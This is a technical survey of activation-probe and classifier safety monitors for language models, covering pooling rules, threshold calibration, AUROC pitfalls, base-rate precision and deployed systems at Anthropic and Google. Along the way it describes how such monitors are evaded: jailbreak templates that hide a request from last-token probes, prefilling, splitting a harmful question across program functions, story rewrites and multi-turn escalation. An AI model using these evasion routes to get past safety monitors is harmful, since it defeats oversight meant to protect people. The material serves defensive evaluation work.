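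The result is still an average, so long texts can dilute it too. A token with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one has 91% of the total weight in a 100-token prompt but 1% in a 100,000-token prompt. The attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in long ones. Training on long prompts as well cut the miss rate to about 1%, so the rule can work on long texts if the training data include them.

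A **rolling mean** raises the alarm only when several neighbouring tokens score highly together. This filters out isolated spikes, but also harmful passages much shorter than the window. With a four-token window, the highest average in the example is −0.5, so the detector doesn't raise the alarm.

**Recurrence.** This rule updates a running score at each token and stores only that one number, whereas a rolling mean stores every score in its window. The constant *α* sets how quickly earlier scores lose influence. With *α* = 0.5, the running score peaks at 1.13 in the example. With *α* = 0.1, it never rises above −0.02, so the detector misses the spike. A high *α* has much the same weakness as the maximum, and a low one can miss brief harmful passages.

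### False alarms and the length of the text

Adding tokens to a text can raise its maximum score but never lower it. Suppose each token of a harmless text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in *n* tokens is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real false-alarm rate grows more slowly with length, but it keeps growing. One of the maximum-based probes in the Gemini study flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of very long ones. It also caught every attack in the long prompts, but this is weak evidence that it can distinguish attacks from harmless text, since it flagged most harmless prompts of that length too.

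He et al. argue that the problem starts in training, where a probe can learn to react to technical terms instead of what the user wants if a few high-scoring tokens dominate the result. They therefore averaged scores over windows of 16 tokens and trained the probe on the mean of the eight highest window scores. On chemical questions, this raised their low-false-positive version of AUROC by 1 to 2 points over a method that concentrates on the single most suspicious window. A penalty on uneven scores in harmless conversations added less than a point.

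The eight windows can overlap, so they are not fully independent. Windows that start one token apart share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme score can raise all eight. In the six-token example, the score of 4 falls in three of the four possible three-token windows.

The maximum also works badly with a direction fitted only to last tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this combination in six cases, and AUROC was lower in all of them than with the last token alone, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. A probe trained with pooling can do much better. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) looked for unsupported claims in answers with a median length of about 740 tokens. Four methods that combined evidence across tokens beat three that used a fixed position. Of the four, the maximum did best on the smaller of two models and tied with the mean on the larger.

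### Jailbreaks that a last-token probe misses

In a jailbreak, the text around a harmful request can change the last token's activation without removing the request. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested how often this makes a probe miss the request. The probes followed the design of SafeSwitch, a defence in which a probe on the prompt's last token controls a component that makes the model refuse. The probes were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

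The main test ran the probes on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, both plain and inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench, which add material such as role play. The probes flagged about 95% of the plain requests, but with the templates they flagged 87% on Mistral, 72% on Llama and 64% on OLMo3. They also flagged 23% to 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so lowering the threshold to catch more jailbreaks would have raised an already high false-positive rate.

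Each probe first compresses the activation into 64 numbers, so it can use only the part of the activation that lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. Doda took the average difference between the missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts, and found that only 2% to 4% of its squared length lay in that subspace, compared with 9% to 13% for plain harmful prompts. A random direction would have about 1.6%, since these models use 4,096 numbers per activation. The missed jailbreaks differed from harmless prompts mostly in ways the probe could not use.

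The jailbreaks that the probes caught lay further along the direction separating plain harmful prompts from harmless ones than the jailbreaks they missed. Within the probe's subspace, the difference between caught and missed jailbreaks had a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78 with that direction. This is less informative than it looks, because the probe's score determines which jailbreaks count as caught, and training had aligned that score with the same direction.

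Widening the probe did not consistently improve jailbreak detection. When Doda widened the compressed layer from 64 numbers to 1,024, the detection rate rose from 72% to 78% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral, and fell from 64% to 56% on OLMo3. A likely reason is that the training data contained no jailbreaks. A wider probe can use more directions, but training on plain prompts does not teach it the ones that matter for jailbreaks.

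Doda then ran the same probes on earlier tokens. In 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, an automatic search found the original request inside the template. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe's highest score within the request averaged at least 0.94 on every model for these jailbreaks, but its score at the last token averaged below 0.18. All 279 would have triggered an alarm at the request.

However, high scores at earlier tokens were just as common in harmless prompts. Taking the maximum over all tokens flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt. On Llama, the maximum averaged 0.998 for XSTest, the same as for the harmful requests located inside jailbreaks. XSTest prompts are short, so length cannot be the main cause of these high maximums. The probe was trained only on last tokens, so its scores at other tokens are probably unreliable. Its high scores on the embedded requests are therefore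 weak evidence that it detected the harm.

Modeling the whole sequence gave better evidence that earlier tokens contain useful information. Doda reduced each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. In each model, every token belongs to one of two unobserved states, and fitting estimates which activations each state produces and how the states follow one another. A prompt's score is the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models, divided by its number of tokens. Doda used no jailbreaks to fit the models or set the threshold.

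| Model | Jailbreaks flagged, last token | Jailbreaks flagged, sequence model | XSTest flagged, last token | XSTest flagged, sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The sequence model lowered both error rates on all three language models. But the harmful requests were in jailbreak templates and the harmless ones were in plain wording, so the sequence model could be reacting partly to the templates. Harmless requests in the same templates would test this. JBShield wrongly flagged most prompts of that kind on two of its five language models. Doda presents the sequence model as a way to diagnose the probe's failures rather than a finished defence.

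### Judging a reply as the model writes it

A detector needs to judge a prompt only once, because the prompt is already complete. A reply arrives token by token, so a detector that waits for the end cannot stop the model from delivering harmful content. It has to judge the reply repeatedly without knowing what comes next, and a single false alarm can cut off a harmless answer.

Training is harder too, because the labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two replies share a harmless opening, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Applying each reply's label to all its tokens pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give more weight in training to the positions with the highest harm scores. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in training loss, while a confident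 false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply increases the loss sharply.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared four pooling rules on replies from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in *When Do Model Internals Help*. They tested each probe on complete replies and again during generation, when a single score above the threshold triggered an alarm. For the test during generation, they set each probe's threshold using the highest score it reached during each of a separate set of harmless replies.

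| Pooling rule | AUROC on complete replies | Harmful replies flagged during generation | Median position of first alarm | Harmless replies flagged during generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.982 | 90.8% | 29% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Last token | 0.972 | 61.8% | 26% | 14.5% |
| Rolling mean | 0.971 | 91.3% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.965 | 82.4% | 15% | 4.7% |

The four rules performed almost equally well on complete replies. During generation, the last-token probe missed more than a third of the harmful replies and raised the most false alarms, probably because its score depends entirely on the token the model has just written. The rolling mean caught the most harmful replies and raised the fewest false alarms. Guan and colleagues measured how early an alarm came relative to the length of the reply, not to where the harmful content began, so an early alarm may still come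 too late.

Monitoring the reply could matter most against prefilling, an attack in which the user supplies the opening words of the model's answer so that the model continues as if it had already agreed. Mitra (2026) tested defences against prefilling in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, but added a note to the paper in November 2026 explaining that errors in the evaluation code leave all of its empirical results unsupported. The paper had originally reported that defences based on the prompt's activations often failed against prefilling, while a probe on the first five tokens of the reply stopped it on all seven models tested.

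The samples were also small. Most tests used 40 prompts per attack, and some follow-ups used 200. Even if the measurements were correct, seeing no successful attacks in 40 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 9%.

Mitra's theoretical argument, which does not depend on the experiments, concerns defences that act only when an activation falls outside a region typical of harmless text. Such a defence cannot stop an attack whose activations stay inside that region. This is true almost by definition, and it does not show how easily an attacker can produce such activations. The argument also covers defences that check every token of the reply, so it gives no reason to expect these to work better than monitoring prompts.

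## Measuring detection rates and false positives

A detector's measured error rates depend on its threshold, on the harmless text in the test, and on whether the researchers count tokens, exchanges or whole sessions. Two papers can therefore report very different error rates for similar detectors, and both may differ from the rates an operator would see in use.

### Calibrating a threshold

Operators usually set the threshold according to the false-positive rate they can tolerate. They run the detector on harmless prompts that weren't used to train it, sort the scores, and place the threshold so that the chosen share of scores lies above it. With 2,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold falls between the 20th and 21st highest scores. The prompts must be new because the detector fits its training examples more closely, so harmless training prompts tend to score lower than new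 ones. A threshold based on them would be too low and cause too many false positives.

The alternative is to choose the threshold to reach a target detection rate. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, set each probe's threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores of 100 harmful AdvBench prompts, so that about 95% of such prompts would score above it. The study's five probes then caught 94% to 98% of another 320 AdvBench prompts. This method keeps detection near its target on similar prompts but doesn't limit false positives.

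A detector's threshold needs recalibrating if the operator changes the direction, the layer or the pooling rule, because the scores change. Updating the guarded model also changes the scores, even if the probe stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model and measured the false-positive rate again. Across 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. In the nine tests of the study's first phase, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-positive rate to its target without new labels.

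The threshold needed for a given false-positive rate also depends on the kind of traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) calibrated several detectors to a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then tested the detectors on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users. A linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of these, depending on the language model. One likely reason is that the probe's training data included other Dolly prompts, so Dolly prompts scored especially low.

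Recalibrating the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5% or less. It also lowered the probe's detection rate, averaged over twelve families of jailbreak, from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The original detection rates were that high partly because the thresholds were too low for real traffic.

### Why AUROC can mislead

Llorente-Saguer's two main ways of fitting a harm direction had nearly the same AUROC, but one missed about 30% fewer harmful prompts than the other at a 1% false-positive rate. The table compares them with four other detectors that Llorente-Saguer ran on the same test set. The figures for the two directions are averages over 12 small language models.

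| Detector | Type | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | Text classifier | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Text classifier | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| Direction optimized for AUROC | Probe | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of means | Probe | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Latent Guard | Probe | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | Text classifier | 0.939 | 30.4% |

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area below a 1% false-positive rate is only 0.01 wide, so it can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that caught no harmful content at false-positive rates below 1%, but all of it at higher rates, would have an AUROC of 0.99.

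ShieldGemma's low detection rate comes mainly from XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 80% to 95% of harmful prompts, depending on their source, when the only harmless prompts were Alpaca's everyday instructions, but 15% to 31% when they were XSTest's. A few high-scoring harmless prompts are enough to raise the threshold, so a detection rate at 1% false positives means little without a description of the harmless prompts.

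The detection rates in the table are also less certain than the AUROCs. The test set had 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on the seven or eight that scored highest. For one of the 12 models, the optimized direction caught 72% of harmful prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 84%. Llorente-Saguer also chose the threshold from the test results, whereas an operator must choose one before seeing the traffic.

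AUROC can be even more misleading for a single kind of attack, because the attack's prompts may all have similar scores. MTK, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, compares a prompt's activations with stored harmful and harmless examples. Its AUROC on Llama-3 was 0.918 for SAA, an attack that puts a harmful request in a template and adds a suffix. MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts at the threshold in use, whereas that AUROC would imply a detection rate above 50% if the harmful and harmless scores had followed bell curves of equal width. On Llama-2, it caught 11% of SAA prompts at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, so most of their scores lay just below the first threshold.

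At a target false positive rate of 1%, none of the four activation- or gradient-based detectors in the study had an average detection rate above 42% across the twelve attack families on any of four models, although their average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

Partial AUROC reduces the problem by using only the low end of the curve. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, use false-positive rates from 0 to 10%. If *A* is the area under that part of the curve, their formula is

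partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (*A* − 0.005) / (0.1 − 0.005)]

Random guessing gives an area of 0.005 in this range and perfect detection gives 0.1. The formula rescales the area so that these values become 0.5 and 1. The invented detector described earlier, which caught 60% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, has an AUROC of about 0.95 but a partial AUROC of only 0.87.

False-positive rates below 1% make up only a tenth of the range from 0% to 10%. The version of AUROC that He and colleagues use puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. In their tests, this measure closely tracked the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

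### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

A detector can appear better than another just because its threshold is lower. Alfano and colleagues compared a probe for cyber misuse with text classifiers, including Kimi K3, a large language model instructed to score text for harm. They set each detector's threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions in the same validation data. Using these thresholds on a separate set of 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 57.6%.

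The probe wrongly flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests, while Kimi K3 wrongly flagged one. On partial AUROC, which compares detectors over the same range of false-positive rates, the three text classifiers in the study scored 0.877 to 0.893 and the probe scored 0.867. The gap between the probe and the lowest-scoring classifier is within sampling error. The probe ranked first on ordinary AUROC, so its position depended on the metric used.

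Part of the mismatch in false positives arose during calibration. Kimi K3 gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so many sessions had the same score, and lowering the threshold by one point could push the false-positive rate over its limit. At the 1% setting, Kimi K3 flagged 23 of the 3,846 harmless validation sessions, while the probe flagged 38.

A fair comparison sets each detector's threshold so that all detectors have the same false-positive rate on the same harmless items. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors with a model's own refusals in this way, setting each monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses.

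### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 90 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% leaves about 500 false alarms and raises precision to about 15%. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges at the 1% false-positive rate would raise precision only to 1.0%.

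In general, if a share *π* of the traffic is harmful, the detection rate is *d* and the false-positive rate is *f*,

precision = *πd* / [*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

The table applies this formula to a detection rate of 90%.

| Share of traffic that is harmful | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 8% | 88.7% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 94.8% |
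| 0.01% | 0.9% | 15.3% |

Many benchmarks have roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so a detector can have excellent precision and F1 on them even if nearly all its alarms would be false in use. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, instead calculates precision assuming that 8% of cases are harmful. The 8% is a rate of malicious user queries, which the paper uses as the closest stand-in for the rate of harmful behaviour. An operator who sees harm much less often would have to recalculate precision using their own rate.

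*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports measured error rates for a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. With those error rates, if 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, the detector's precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%.

Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. The 7.6% figure assumes that 27% of the harmless runs were hard cases. At the same attack rate, precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only hard ones. To estimate precision, an operator therefore needs to know both how rare harm is and how much of the harmless traffic resembles it.

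How much low precision matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Sending 10,089 exchanges to human reviewers to find 90 harmful ones may be impractical. In a cascade, a second classifier checks those exchanges instead. They make up only about 1% of the traffic, so this is practical even if the second classifier needs a lot of compute. If it cleared 95% of the harmless exchanges it received, about 500 false alarms would remain. But the first detector has already misjudged those harmless exchanges, so they are probably harder to classify than average.

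### Exchanges, sessions and other units

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of exchanges in a session, much as it does with the number of tokens in a text. If a detector has a 0.1% chance of flagging each harmless exchange, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 50 harmless exchanges is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. A detector that seems very accurate per exchange could therefore interrupt about one such session in 20.

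Errors are seldom independent. The exchanges in a session usually share a user, a topic and a vocabulary, and the activations for each new exchange depend on the earlier text. A session on malware analysis might trigger the detector repeatedly, while one on recipes never does. If the detector flagged either every exchange in a session or none, a rate of 0.1% per exchange would also be 0.1% per session. The true session rate will usually lie between 0.1% and 4.9%, and the operator has to measure it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that sudden spikes also make real traffic correlated over time.

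Alfano and colleagues measured false positives per session and per chunk, where a chunk is a distinct request, action or explanation within a recorded session. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, their probe flagged 5.44% of the entirely harmless test sessions and 0.80% of the chunks in them. Sessions in the test set averaged about 19 chunks. If the harmless sessions were about that long and the errors were independent, roughly 14% of those sessions would have contained a false alarm, so the false alarms were probably clustered in fewer sessions.

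Alfano and colleagues calibrated on sessions rather than chunks because a single false alarm can interrupt a session. They first set separate thresholds for requests and replies, because harmless requests and harmless replies had different score distributions. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount to keep the share of harmless validation sessions with any alarm within the target.

The detection rate also depends on whether chunks or sessions are counted. At the stricter 1% setting, the probe caught 65% of harmful chunks but 80% of sessions containing one, because a single alarm anywhere in a session counted as a detection. At the 5% setting, the first alarm came before the first harmful chunk in 279 of the 2,828 harmful sessions and after it in 795. Both groups count as detected, although some of the early alarms may have been false and the late ones came after the harm had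 begun.

### How much a small test can show

Three of Schwarz's five probes flagged none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but their true false-positive rates could still be about 1.5%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Schwarz reports. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 250 prompts, this chance falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 1.5%. At that rate, a probe would raise about 15,000 false alarms per million similar prompts.

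Testing on more harmless items gives a tighter upper limit on the false positive rate. At the 1% setting, all three text classifiers in Alfano and colleagues' study flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, so the upper limit for each is about 0.12%. When a test produces no false positives, the limit is roughly 3.7 divided by the number of items. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would therefore take about 7,400 harmless items with no false positives.

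Calibration also needs enough data. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), which concerns factory inspection but uses the same statistics, points out that 150 normal items cannot guarantee a 1% false-positive rate with 95% confidence. Even if the operator sets the threshold at the highest of the 150 scores, the true rate will exceed 1% if none of those items came from the highest-scoring 1% of all normal items. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22%, and reducing it to below 5% takes at least 299 items.

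With fewer than 100 harmless test items, even one false alarm puts the measured false positive rate above 1%. Bajwa and Poesio therefore give no detection rate at 1% false positives for test sets that small.

All these calculations assume independent items. A thousand exchanges from ten users are a less reliable guide to future traffic than a thousand from different users, because one user's unusual habits can affect a hundred results. Alfano and colleagues accounted for this on their main test set by keeping related conversations together when they estimated sampling error. Confidence intervals of this kind also leave out the uncertainty from testing only a few categories of harm.

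### Errors in the labels

Labels can describe either the request or the reply. If a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the request is harmful but the reply is not. A detector that reads only the reply is then correct to raise no alarm, but this counts as a miss if the dataset labels the whole exchange by its request.

Counting harmful replies requires judging whether each reply is harmful. The simplest method searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". It counts refusals worded differently as harmful replies, so a detector that correctly passes them appears to have missed harmful content. Language-model judges are more flexible but also make mistakes. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge from HarmBench had marked as harmful, only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore describe their detection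 rates as the share of attack prompts caught, which may be very different from the share of harmful replies prevented.

Schwarz labelled 900 requests by hand and then had a language model label them without seeing the original labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 94.2% of the requests. Leaving out the 18 pairs of requests in which the model directly contradicted a label changed AUROC by at most 0.023. This is some reassurance that labelling errors had little effect on AUROC, although a second human reviewer would have been a better check.

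Very low false-positive rates are much more sensitive to label errors. If 0.5% of the items labeled harmless in a test are actually harmful, a perfect detector will flag them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, ten times the 0.05% rate in the base-rate example. To measure such low rates, researchers need to recheck the flagged items that were labeled harmless.

Alfano and colleagues' results suggest that such errors can be common. Their probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.80% in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read the flagged chunks from harmful sessions, many appeared to contain harm that the language-model judge had missed. The test also excluded chunks that the judge had left unlabelled because it could not decide on an answer. The measured rates therefore describe the clearer cases, and missed harm and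 false positives would probably both be more common in ambiguous ones. The probe also had an advantage over the text classifiers because its training labels came from the same judge as the test labels.

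## Results from systems built for real traffic

A detector for live traffic has to raise very few false alarms and add little to the cost of running the model. Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI have each published a detailed account of an activation-based detector designed to meet these requirements.

| | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Gemini probes | Iris Cyber Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Beam (Reflection AI) |
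| Harm covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Text scored | Prompt and reply | Prompt only | Every step of an agent's session |
| Layers used | All | One, near the middle | One |
| What each training label covers | A whole exchange | A whole prompt | One request, action or explanation |

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Constitutional Classifiers++ builds on 2025 work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who looked for jailbreak detectors that need little compute. Their linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, with almost no extra compute. Retraining the model's final layer as a detector worked better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. The probes also worked as the first stage of a cascade, and Constitutional Classifiers++ uses them that way.

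Anthropic's previous safeguards had one text classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by splitting a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asking the model to reassemble it. The new system scores the prompt and reply together, so it can react when the model starts reassembling the question.

The linear probe uses activations from every layer. During training, a rolling mean smooths its scores over 16 tokens. In use, a running score replaces the rolling mean. The training data are synthetic exchanges based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about weapons-related content. A larger classifier labels each exchange with a probability of harm.

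As described earlier, the training loss gives more weight to the positions with the highest harm scores. The weight of the token at position *t*, with smoothed score *z*ₜ, is

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*τ*)

The sum runs over all positions in the exchange, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the constant *τ* to 1. The usual loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If an exchange has only two positions, scoring −3 and 3 (harm probabilities of 5% and 95%), the second gets about 400 times the weight of the first.

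| Correct label | Plain average of the two losses | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.55 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.55 | 3.04 |

With a plain average, the loss is the same in both cases, but the weighted loss is more than 50 times as high if the exchange is harmless.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract weapons information. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless science requests.

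In the finished system, exchanges that the probe flags go to a text classifier, also fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a mildly positive probe score.

Combining the probe with the text classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe and the text classifier agreed less in how they ranked exchanges than two text classifiers did. The combination let through fewer attacks than either detector alone. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test set, which favours the combination, but equal weights did nearly as well.

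### Refusals, costs and red-teaming

Anthropic ran the system on Sonnet 4.5's production traffic throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scored exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one for every 110 exchanges escalated.

The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. The detection rate in deployment is unknown, because calculating it would require knowing how many harmful exchanges passed unflagged. The evidence on detection comes from red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguards. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested.

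| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

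The 40-fold reduction in compute reported in the paper's abstract is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Relative to the older pair of classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold.

The probe accounts for roughly an eightfold reduction in compute. In the text-only cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute, so escalating 5.5% of traffic takes an average of about 0.055 units. The remaining 5.4-fold reduction came from adopting a cascade and from more efficient text classifiers.

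The probe did not reduce refusals, since both systems that used only exchange classifiers had lower refusal rates than the one with the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original 2025 system, but their own version of that system had a rate of only 0.073%.

For the red-teaming, Anthropic paid people to find a single strategy that would make the model answer eight questions about weapons. It counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the system that included the probe and found one serious vulnerability. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight.

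The requirement for detail matters because disguising a request to get past the detector can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

This system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four, but one event is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, a system as vulnerable as the text-only cascade would have had at most one vulnerability in that many attempts about half the time, and a system as vulnerable as the older pair of classifiers about 12% of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that this system is not dramatically weaker, but only weak evidence that it is stronger. With automated tools and a lot of effort, expert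 red-teamers outside the bounty programme also found strategies that worked against the text-only cascade on all eight questions.

These figures cover only weapons-related harm. Cyber misuse may be harder to separate from legitimate work. Anthropic expects the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses (*System Card*, 2026). They cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

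### Google's probes and million-token prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and the activations for a full set of such prompts don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training. Training a probe on long prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much as training it on short ones, so they looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

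Pooling across tokens was the main obstacle, because averaging dilutes a short harmful request in a long prompt, and taking the maximum raises more false alarms as the text gets longer. The running score proposed by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues missed only 1.7% of attacks in long prompts, but it still flagged 14% of very long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

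Kramár and colleagues developed two alternatives. MultiMax has several scoring heads with separate weights and adds up each head's highest score anywhere in the prompt. The other design takes an attention-weighted average inside every ten-token window and keeps the highest one. The length of the surrounding text therefore barely changes a harmful passage's effect on the average in its window. The researchers chose this second design, with ten heads, as their main probe.

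The threshold was chosen to minimize a weighted sum of error rates on short prompts, with weights of 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. A one-point rise in false positives on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. This weighting reflects how rare attacks are in real traffic, but it also allows a probe to have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks.

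The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to classify the same text. None of the three probes was trained on long prompts.

| Test set | Mean probe | Attention probe | Windowed attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long, ordinary | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
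| Short, about security | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn, about security | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed design missed 3% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 88% for ordinary attention, but it raised about one more false alarm per hundred very long harmless prompts. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and improves programs, found a different probe that performed about as well overall.

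Multi-turn attacks were harder to detect, even though the training data included some. These conversations begin innocently and become malicious over several turns, so the evidence may not fit in any ten-token window. The windowed probe missed about a quarter of them. Its false-positive rate on similar harmless conversations is uncertain because the test set was probably small. Every rate reported for that set is a multiple of 1/61, so it probably had 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged seven. The true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 22%.

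The researchers applied publicly known jailbreaks, such as adding a suffix, to the short attacks in the test set. Surprisingly, the windowed probe missed 2.4% of these, compared with 8.6% of the plain attacks. The jailbreak wording itself may have raised the probe's score, as with Doda's sequence model. No test set included harmless requests in the same jailbreaks to check this.

The probe did worst on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, missing 42.5% of them. Each attack was rewritten only once, without feedback from the probe, so the test is static in the sense used here, although Kramár and colleagues call it adaptive. They had first tried revising attacks over several rounds, but found that this was not significantly better than rewriting them once. The test does not show how well the probe would resist an attacker who could see its decisions. The researchers conclude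 that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

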